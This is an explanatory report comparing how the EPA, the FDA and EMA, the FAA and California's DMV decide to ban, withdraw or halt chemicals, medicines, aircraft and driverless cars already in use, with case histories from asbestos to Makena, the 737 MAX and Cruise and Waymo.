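In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred the EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA must now include the risk to especially exposed or vulnerable groups in that decision. When it chooses a remedy, it must compare its chosen rule with at least one main alternative, but it no longer has to work through every less burdensome option. Congress also required the EPA to review chemicals already in use, which it could previously leave alone,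 and restrict those that present too great a risk, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explained.

Courts must still set aside a rule that lacks "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate after considering the whole record, including evidence against the agency's position. This test is stricter than the usual American one, under which judges ask only whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

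### The 2024 ban and its survival

The EPA tried again in March 2024 with a narrower rule. It covers chrysotile, the form of asbestos that American companies still used. The agency found that exposure can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs), cancers of the larynx and ovary, and asbestosis. The rule bans manufacture, import, processing, distribution and commercial use for a list of remaining products. According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), these include replacement brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, and companies' deadlines to stop range from months to years. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

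Companies and trade associations went back to the Fifth Circuit, where they cited the 1991 decision and argued that the EPA had not shown a ban to be necessary when milder measures were available (Gelman, 2025, *Asbestos Ban Under Fire*). The EPA considered reopening the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea in July. In May 2026 Olin, one of the few American companies that had used chrysotile to make chlorine, withdrew its case and asked the EPA for two more years to comply (Bloomberg Law, *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*). That month the remaining trade associations stopped asking the court to overturn the EPA's risk evaluation but kept their other arguments (American Chemistry Council et al., 2026). According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), a campaign group and party to the case, a government lawyer said at the June hearing that if the EPA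 could not ban asbestos, it was "unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical".

In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed every challenge to the 2024 asbestos ban on 19 November 2026 without ruling on whether the EPA had enough evidence. None of the challengers had established standing, the right to sue based on a concrete injury. The trade associations barely addressed standing in their opening brief. The steelworkers' union, which wanted stronger protection for some workers, did not name a single affected member, according to Gelman. Health groups and firefighters who wanted a wider ban also failed to establish standing. The ban remains in force as the EPA wrote it, and Gelman calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

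Its survival reveals little about whether the evidence was good enough. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. The EPA had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and set strict conditions for the other 13 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges threw out both the restrictions and the finding of unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that they found the agency's risk assessment lacked substantial evidence and did not use the best available science, and concludes that the EPA cannot play down contrary information without a robust reason. Engelhardt expressly left open what that judgment means for later cases. The 2016 reform made it easier to choose a ban, but the EPA can still lose at the earlier stage of proving the risk.

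A differently worded law can require less proof. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous under the law on contaminated sites. The listing does not ban either chemical. The law covers substances that "may" present a substantial danger. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the judges read this as requiring a serious and real risk, but not certainty that harm will follow.

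### Delay, and the case for review

The danger of asbestos was already known when the EPA began its proceedings in 1979. In 1970 a Senate committee had cited statistics suggesting that 20,000 of 50,000 insulation workers were likely to die of asbestosis, lung cancer or mesothelioma. The EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos in 2024, 45 years after the proceedings began.

The courts caused only part of this delay. The EPA took ten years to produce its first rule, then chose not to repair it. After losing on benzene, OSHA did the extra analysis and reinstated the same limit. OSHA's task was easier because it lacked only one estimate, while the EPA would have had to analyse every milder option for each product. Whoever is at fault, under an ordinary chemicals rule the product normally stays on the market, and people keep breathing the substance, while the agency improves its case.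 A drug regulator can sometimes suspend a medicine before it argues its case.

Defenders of strict review point out that a ban can also cause deaths. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, and the EPA had estimated in separate proceedings that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year, though strict controls could reduce this to one. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives in 13 years. Unless an agency compares these risks, it can't know whether its ban helps. Agencies also have limited staff and money. Nakayama (1992) cites a judge's complaint that one effort had used $7.6 million and 150 staff years of work to prevent a single cancer death every 13 years. Chief Justice Burger wrote more generally in the benzene case that "perfect safety is a chimera".

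This argument is strong for pipe and shingles, where the ban would have cost tens of millions of dollars per life saved and the EPA had ignored a known danger from the main substitute. It is weaker for brakes, where the EPA expected to save more than 100 lives at a comparatively low cost and substitutes were already in use in new vehicles. Both kinds of ban failed the "least burdensome" test, which required the agency to analyse every milder option, however good the case for a ban. The 1989 rule would have ended production of replacement asbestos brakes in August 1996, but the EPA did not ban them again until 2024.

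## When do drug regulators withdraw a medicine they approved?

Asbestos stayed on sale for decades while the EPA tried to prove its case against it, but a drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and works. Drug regulators face harder decisions when new evidence counts against a medicine that many patients already take. They then judge its benefit-risk balance, or whether its expected good still outweighs its expected harm for the people who use it. They have no fixed limit like HSE's 1 in 1,000 a year. A treatment that kills one patient in a hundred may be worth having if the disease would kill most of them, but the same risk would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

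### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Oldham Kelsey, an FDA official, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. Merrell dropped its application once the birth defects became known, according to Global Health NOW. About 20,000 American patients had already taken the drug, in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial.

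Kelsey had little legal support. According to an FDA history, a 1938 act let a company start selling a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so delays by a slow or overworked official favored the company. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that it was effective as well as safe. Congress also told the agency to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, according to the FDA's list of the changes.

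The demand for proof of effectiveness gave the FDA a second reason to withdraw a drug, though what went wrong with thalidomide was mainly a matter of safety. A medicine can lose its approval without anyone finding a new danger, because even a small risk is too much if the drug doesn't help patients.

### How a medicine gains and loses approval

In the United States, the FDA's drug centre ordinarily reviews the maker's trials before approving a drug for a stated use. Serious diseases without a good treatment have a faster route, called accelerated approval. The maker may rely on an early sign that the drug probably helps, such as a laboratory measurement, but must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, by the FDA official Celia Witten (2023), describes what happens if that trial fails. The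 drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company has 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. A committee of outside experts advises the agency's leadership, which decides whether to withdraw the approval.

The rules allow the FDA to withdraw a drug if evidence demonstrates that it "is not shown to be safe or effective". The agency only has to show that the maker's proof of safety or effectiveness is no longer adequate, not that the drug is harmful or useless.

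In the European Union, committees at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assess the evidence and the European Commission makes the binding decision. EU law lets the authorities suspend, revoke or change a medicine's authorisation if the medicine is harmful, doesn't work, or has risks that outweigh its benefits. After a suspension, the company can ask to resume sales when it has better data.

These procedures take time, and patients keep taking the drug in the meantime. The 1962 amendments therefore also created the power to suspend a drug as an "imminent hazard" before any hearing, but no one used this power for 15 years.

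### Phenformin and the emergency power

Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976 the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. The agency began ordinary withdrawal proceedings the following May, with hearings due to start in October. But a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, had already petitioned for an emergency suspension, and on 25 July 1977 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, ordered one.

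*Forsham v. Califano* (Corcoran, 1977), a federal court's ruling on the case, sets out the estimates Califano relied on. By these estimates, phenformin killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 users each year, or 4 to 60 people a month. The rate was 5 to 80 times that of other widely used drugs known to cause deaths. If the ordinary process took another six to twelve months, between 10 and 700 people might die in the meantime.

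The highest estimate is twice HSE's limit for workers and the lowest is an eighth of it, so a regulator with a fixed limit would not have known which side phenformin was on. Califano did not need to know. He weighed five considerations:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary process ran its course
- how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime
- what would happen to current patients if the drug disappeared suddenly, given the other treatments they could switch to
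- how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal anyway
- whether anything short of suspension would protect the public.

Seven doctors and six of their patients sued. They argued that Congress had meant the power for a true crisis, and that much of the data on phenformin had long been available. Judge Corcoran ruled that the power applied if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could realistically finish. He added that the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-evaluating the old data. The doctors also said that new warnings on the label might reduce the deaths, but Corcoran thought Califano could reasonably doubt that warnings would work fast enough.

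Corcoran asked only whether Califano's decision had a rational connection to the facts, a much easier test than the EPA faced over asbestos. He accepted that respectable scientists disagreed about phenformin but held that their disagreement did not make the suspension arbitrary. His ruling was preliminary. He let the suspension stand but denied the government final judgment because the two sides still disputed important facts.

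The suspension was less abrupt than the law allowed. Califano gave patients 90 days to change treatment, so general sales could continue until 23 October, by which time the ordinary hearings were due to have begun. He also arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The plaintiffs said the law gave him no power to do either, but Corcoran found both measures "eminently reasonable".

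The same consumer group later asked for a ban on phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug. Health secretary Margaret Heckler refused. According to the Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONE/OXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER*, she concluded that new labels could limit the drug to patients for whom nothing else worked.

### Vioxx and the other painkillers

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, belonged to a group of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. These drugs were supposed to avoid the ulcers and gut bleeding that older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause. In one large trial, Vioxx caused serious bleeding less often than naproxen, but patients who took it had about twice the rate of deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The trial had no placebo group, so it was hard to tell whether Vioxx was harming people's hearts or naproxen, which affects blood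 clotting, was protecting them.

A trial called APPROVe supplied that comparison. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, and *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the participants' heart and blood vessel problems. The researchers randomly assigned 1,287 people to take 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to take a placebo, for three years. Committees that did not know who had taken which pill confirmed blood-clotting events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). That is about one extra event for every 140 people who took Vioxx for a year. Ten people died in each group.

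On 30 September 2004, the safety board recommended stopping the trial two months early. Merck took Vioxx off the market that month, before the FDA had ordered any action.

Bresalier and colleagues found that the extra cardiovascular risk from rofecoxib appeared only after 18 months, which suggested that shorter courses were safe. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), weakened that finding. With longer follow-up and a somewhat different set of outcomes, the relative risk was 1.79 and changed little over time, so the danger may have begun early.

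APPROVe also did not measure how much pain relief Vioxx gave, because it had enrolled people who did not expect to need long-term anti-inflammatory drugs. Someone with severe arthritis might accept the drug's harm in exchange for that relief. In February 2005 the FDA asked its outside advisers about all the COX-2 inhibitors, the group of drugs that includes Vioxx. They agreed unanimously that all of them raised the risk of heart disease and stroke. According to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*, they still voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on the market, 17 to 13 to keep Bextra, and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return.

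Ten of the advisers had ties to drug companies, and they voted 9 to 1 in favour of Vioxx and 9 to 1 in favour of Bextra. Without their votes, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against Vioxx and 12 to 8 against Bextra, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The ties don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, since experts who have run trials of a drug may have a higher opinion of it.

The FDA did not follow the vote on Bextra. Two of its senior officials, Jenkins and Seligman, concluded in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2005) that the data were not enough to rank the three drugs by their risk to the heart, or to show clearly that they were worse than the older painkillers. But Bextra had a higher rate of life-threatening skin reactions than the others and no demonstrated advantage to make up for it, so they recommended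 asking its maker, Pfizer, to withdraw it, and Pfizer did. Celebrex and the older prescription drugs stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Jenkins and Seligman left open the possibility of Merck bringing Vioxx back, but it never did.

### Rosiglitazone: one body of evidence, two decisions

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, was another diabetes pill. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval of 3% to 98%. Most of those trials were short and were not designed to study the heart. The RECORD trial, which was designed to do so, followed 4,447 patients for more than five years and found almost no difference in deaths and hospital admissions from heart and circulatory disease between patients who were given rosiglitazone and those who were not.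 Critics pointed out that RECORD's doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and that this could have affected the events they reported.

In July 2010, 12 of 33 FDA advisers wanted rosiglitazone off the market, ten wanted restrictions on its sale, and most of the others wanted stronger warnings or no change. On 23 September the American and European regulators announced their decisions together. The EMA recommended suspending the drug throughout the EU because it could find no further measure that would reduce the risk to the heart. The FDA kept it on sale, but only for patients already taking it successfully and those who could not control their blood sugar with anything else.

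The FDA and the EMA both thought the evidence of harm was worrying but incomplete, and both knew that patients had other drugs available. They disagreed about whether a small group of patients might still need this one, and whether doctors could be trusted to prescribe it only to that group. The FDA then asked for an independent re-examination of the RECORD trial, in which researchers at Duke University broadly confirmed the original result. The FDA lifted its main restrictions in 2013, but by then few doctors were prescribing the drug. The restriction had proved easier to reverse than the suspension, though the later evidence doesn't show that the EMA's decision was unreasonable in 2010.

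### Makena: twelve years on the market

Phenformin and Vioxx were taken off the market because of the harm they did. Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, lost its approval mainly because nobody could confirm that it worked.

The original evidence for Makena was a single American trial from 2003. *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reported that 11.4% of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 32 weeks, compared with 19.6% of those on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier. In 2011 the FDA gave Makena accelerated approval, reasoning that fewer early births would probably mean fewer sick babies, and required a second trial to check.

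In *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,130 women to the hormone 17-OHPC and 578 to placebo. The share who gave birth before 35 weeks was 11.0% in the hormone group and 11.5% in the placebo group. Serious illness or death among the newborns was slightly more common with the hormone (5.6% against 5.0%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

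The trial took nine years, partly because the injection was already approved and American doctors treated it as standard care. The FDA therefore required only a tenth of the participants to come from North America, and more than three-quarters came from outside the United States. Covis, the company that owned Makena by the end, then argued that these women were at lower risk than those in the first trial. This argument had some merit, because the researchers had expected about 30% of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks and little more than 10% did. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.71 to 1.26, so the trial could not exclude a 29% reduction in early births.

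The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and Covis asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. Witten, who presided, recorded that the advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies. They also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show the drug to be effective. The member who abstained correctly said that nobody could call the drug ineffective either, but the law did not require the FDA to prove that it was. Another adviser, Dr Ellenberg, pointed out that no study can prove that a drug has no effect.

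The last vote was 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. Covis had argued that women at high risk, many of them Black, would be left without treatment, and that patients would turn to versions made by pharmacies under weaker quality controls. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had called Makena the only option available in 2020, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). Ellenberg answered that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". Makena's known risks, which included blood clots and allergic reactions, were modest, but the advisers saw no proven benefit to weigh against them.

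In March 2023, Covis offered to withdraw Makena but asked for time to let women finish their 21-week course. The FDA refused and ended approval on 6 April (FDA, 2023). Califano had given phenformin patients 90 days because stopping a drug that controlled their diabetes could hurt them. The FDA had no such reason to wait with Makena, which nobody had shown to work. Its decision came two and a half years after the proposal to withdraw the drug (Craven, 2023) and four and a half years after the last patient's visit in the second trial. Congress changed the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals in December 2022, too late to apply to Makena.

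### A ban for one group of patients

Covis had also suggested keeping Makena for a smaller, higher-risk group. The advisers thought the company had not justified this, but the idea is consistent with how benefits and risks are judged, since the same product can be good for some patients and bad for others. A dispute over electric shocks shows how hard it can be to write such distinctions into law.

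The FDA may ban a medical device that presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" if better labelling can't solve the problem. In 2020 it banned devices that give people electric shocks through the skin to stop them from hurting themselves or attacking others. It cited burns, pain, panic and depression, and found only weak evidence that the shocks had a lasting effect. *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs, 2022) reports that the FDA had used this power only twice before. The center, in Massachusetts, treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom have blinded themselves or broken their own bones, and it had used the shocks on some of them. Other doctors could still use similar devices to help people stop smoking.

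The centre and the families of its patients went to court, saying that other treatments had failed. A federal appeals court struck down the ban by two votes to one without deciding whether the devices were dangerous. In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Sentelle (2021) accepted that a risk might be reasonable for one use and not for another. But another law forbids the FDA to interfere with a doctor's decision to use a legally sold device for any condition, so the agency could only ban a device for all uses. Since these devices remained legal for smokers, doctors could also use them to treat self-injury.

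According to RAPS, Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented and thought a ban limited to the unreasonably dangerous uses made good sense. Oddly, the majority's reading meant that the FDA could protect one group of patients only by taking the device away from others who might benefit. Congress sided with the agency in 2022 by giving it power to ban particular uses of a device, and in March 2024, eight years after its first proposal, the FDA proposed the same ban again, according to ANCOR's *FDA Proposes Ban on Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024).

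### Elevidys and Ixchiq

Two American decisions from 2025 also depended on who the patients were and what other treatments they had. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. In July the FDA asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but agreed within days. Later that month the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, and in November it limited the approved use to them and added its strongest warning. The EMA's committee, which was considering the therapy for the first time, recommended refusing it because the main trial had not shown that it improved movement.

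Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a weakened live virus, and some people, most of them elderly, became seriously ill after vaccination. In July 2025 the EMA lifted a temporary ban on giving it to people over 65, and advised doctors to use it only where the risk of infection was significant. The FDA was stricter this time, and suspended the American licence in August. Chikungunya rarely spreads within the mainland United States, so the vaccine was mainly for travellers, who could also choose a newer vaccine without live virus. The EMA had to consider places such as the French island of Réunion, which had just had a large outbreak.

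### Why companies usually withdraw first

Regulators rarely remove a medicine formally. Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA had to force off the market, according to Fortune (2023). In every earlier case, the maker withdrew the drug once the agency had made its intentions clear.

In their memo on Bextra, Jenkins and Seligman recommended asking Pfizer to withdraw the drug and starting formal proceedings only if it refused. A voluntary withdrawal saves the FDA years of work and spares the company a public hearing about its product's dangers. The company may also have few sales left to protect, because doctors tend to stop prescribing a drug after serious warnings. Lawsuits are another reason to withdraw. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, and every month of further sales would have added more patients who could sue.

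A voluntary withdrawal can be much faster than one ordered by a regulator, as it was with Vioxx, but it depends on the maker having more to lose by keeping the drug on the market than by withdrawing it. Covis resisted withdrawing Makena for two and a half years, while doctors could still prescribe it, and offered to withdraw it only a few weeks before the final decision.

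## What makes a regulator stop aircraft or driverless cars already in service?

After one of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018, neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the others, although the FAA soon estimated that the same fault would cause many more crashes if it wasn't fixed. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after a second crash, and later than most other countries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, has acted after much less harm. In 2023 it stopped one company's cars after a single pedestrian was hurt, and in 2026 it barred another company's cars from freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt, according to the company.

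### The first crash

The Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS relied on that sensor alone, so it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The FAA had left final approval of MCAS to Boeing, and FAA engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the crash, according to an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020).

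Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. According to a staff memo for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the directive warned of "possible impact with terrain" and referred crews to an existing procedure for a tail surface that starts moving by itself. The FAA had already decided that Boeing must change the design, but it relied on pilots to catch the fault until the change was made.

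### How the FAA projected 15 more crashes

In December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years, even with the emergency directive in force. The estimate, which assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, appears in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in September 2020.

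The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the general formula behind such estimates:

fleet risk = expected number of times the fault occurs × chance that it ends in disaster × severity

For the 737 MAX, the engineers assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired, and that a crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground. Their estimate of 15 crashes implies that they expected MCAS to misfire about 1,500 times. If one pilot in ten failed to respond properly, the same formula would give 150 crashes.

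The FAA had little basis for the figure of 1 in 100. AVweb reported that the inspector general later found the agency lacked quantifiable data on human factors. Boeing had some relevant evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfire and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expected pilots to react in about four seconds. The House committee found no sign that Boeing ever told the FAA about this result. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew had landed safely, so by December one of the two known occurrences had ended in a crash. Two cases are weak evidence, and other crews might have dealt with the fault without reporting it, but one crash in two occurrences suggests that 1 in 100 was too low.

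The House committee described the FAA's projection for the 737 MAX as one fatal crash every two years. That rate was an average over 30 years, for a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. Only 387 were in service by March 2019, about a twelfth of that total. By a rough calculation, the FAA's figures imply one crash in about 25 years for a fleet of 387, or one in 12 if the average fleet over the 30 years was half the final total. On those assumptions, the chance of a second crash within five months was between 1% and 3%.

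### Why the aircraft kept flying

The figure of 15 crashes was enough to show that Boeing had to fix MCAS. To decide whether airlines should stop flying the aircraft in the meantime, the FAA's method uses separate measures, including the deaths expected in the next 90 days and over the whole repair period. The FAA expected Boeing to finish the repair by July 2019, and Boeing was aiming for 12 April.

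FAA engineers have guidelines for how much fleet risk is too much, but no figure at which an aircraft must stop flying. Only the head of the agency can ground one. The National Academies thought engineers should not have a fixed threshold for this, but stressed that the head of the agency needs to see and understand the risk estimates. The House committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate for the 737 MAX. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. He defended the decision to rely on crews until the new software arrived, saying "Pilots are part of the system". In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off".

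Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash. But he later confirmed in writing that it had known after the crash about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. The FAA therefore already knew what was wrong, had a procedure for pilots and expected a repair within months. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft.

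### Three days in March

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The next day China's aviation regulator became the first to ground the model. By 12 March the authorities in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had done the same, according to the House committee.

On 11 March the FAA told other countries that it had no data on which to act. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding.

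Some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the two crashes looked alike, NBC San Diego reported from a later inspector general's review. On 12 March one engineer estimated in a draft that the fleet's risk was more than 13 times the agency's guideline. According to Shepardson, an FAA official took this to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. That equals about one crash every seven months, whereas the December figures implied one every 12 to 25 years for the same fleet. Senior officials wanted to sort out the raw data from the crashes first. The inspector general concluded that the FAA's steps were in line with its usual process, according to HSToday.

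The FAA changed its mind after receiving new evidence on the morning of 13 March. Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid paths of the two flights, and they matched. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS operates only when they are. Bahrami told the House committee's staff that he walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". Canada had barred the aircraft a few hours earlier, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the crashes (AIN, 2019).

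Elwell used a power to issue immediate orders in an emergency, rather than an airworthiness directive, which requires a finding that the design has an unsafe condition. In the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), he cited the wreckage and satellite data and found similarities that justified investigating the "possibility of a shared cause", but he gave no probability of another crash.

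The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. During that time, engineers found problems unrelated to the crashes, such as wires that ran too close together in about a dozen places. Boeing asked to leave the wires alone, and the FAA refused. To end the grounding, the agency required repairs to each aircraft before it flew again and new pilot training, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*.

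### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the California DMV the next day and showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company did not mention that the car had moved again. Officials learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that Cruise denied holding anything back and said it had shared the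 material proactively.

On 24 October the California DMV immediately suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It suspended the permit to carry the public because the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's second *Order of Suspension* (2023) covered test vehicles, none of which had been involved in the crash. The DMV reasoned that these cars might have the same weakness, and that running them before it could judge their safety posed an "unreasonable risk to the public". It treated the omission from the video as a further ground for finding an unreasonable risk, because it could not assess the cars properly without full information.

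When California's DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, it wrote only that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The EPA, by contrast, needs substantial evidence before it can call a chemical's risk "unreasonable". The DMV could act on doubt because nobody may run a driverless car in California without its permit. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but its cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, and the company had to show that it had corrected the faults before they could return.

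After an earlier crash between a Cruise taxi and a fire engine, the DMV had taken the milder step of asking the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. After the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. The driverless taxi service never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept driving into roadworks. In one case, three of them entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely online.

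On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in California once that year because of safety problems.

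The DMV took no action against Waymo's city services. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that these services were still giving more than half a million rides a week across the country. It also reported Waymo's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

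### What the regulators gave weight to

Fleet statistics had little visible influence on any of these decisions. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX when its engineers projected 15 crashes, and when it later grounded the aircraft, it cited other evidence. The DMV's orders against Cruise contain no crash rate. Waymo lost access to the freeways despite a good average record.

Knowing the cause of a failure was not enough to make regulators halt service. After the Lion Air crash, knowing the defect made it easier for the FAA to leave the aircraft in service, because the agency could tell pilots what to do and Boeing could start on a repair. After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA at first kept the aircraft flying because it did not yet know the cause. It grounded them after evidence emerged that the known fault had probably recurred despite the instructions given to pilots. Similarly, the DMV acted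 when Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company had tried to stop them.

A regulator can still act on a single failure. The DMV did so with Cruise, and so did the FAA in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours. The FAA could not rely on better piloting to prevent another such failure, and memories of 2019 presumably made officials less willing to wait.

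Candour mattered most in the Cruise case, where the DMV made the company's incomplete account a separate ground for suspension. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of proving that the 737 MAX met the rules and did not reveal critical details, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing's silence probably did more damage than Cruise's, but the FAA could not hold against Boeing what it did not know, and Elwell's order doesn't mention the subject. The press accounts of the Waymo decision describe no similar complaint, which may be one reason Waymo kept its city services while Cruise had to stop all its driverless service. The other likely reason is that Waymo's failures happened on one kind of road, while Cruise's car could have met a pedestrian anywhere.

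The influence of other regulators is harder to judge. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that some 40 countries had barred the 737 MAX before the United States did. Bahrami attributes the FAA's decision to the new evidence alone. The timing is consistent with that account, but also with the FAA acting because it was isolated. The regulators that acted earlier had no better data, but they were willing to stop the aircraft until someone showed it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that it was dangerous.

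### Does stopping a safer driver cost lives?

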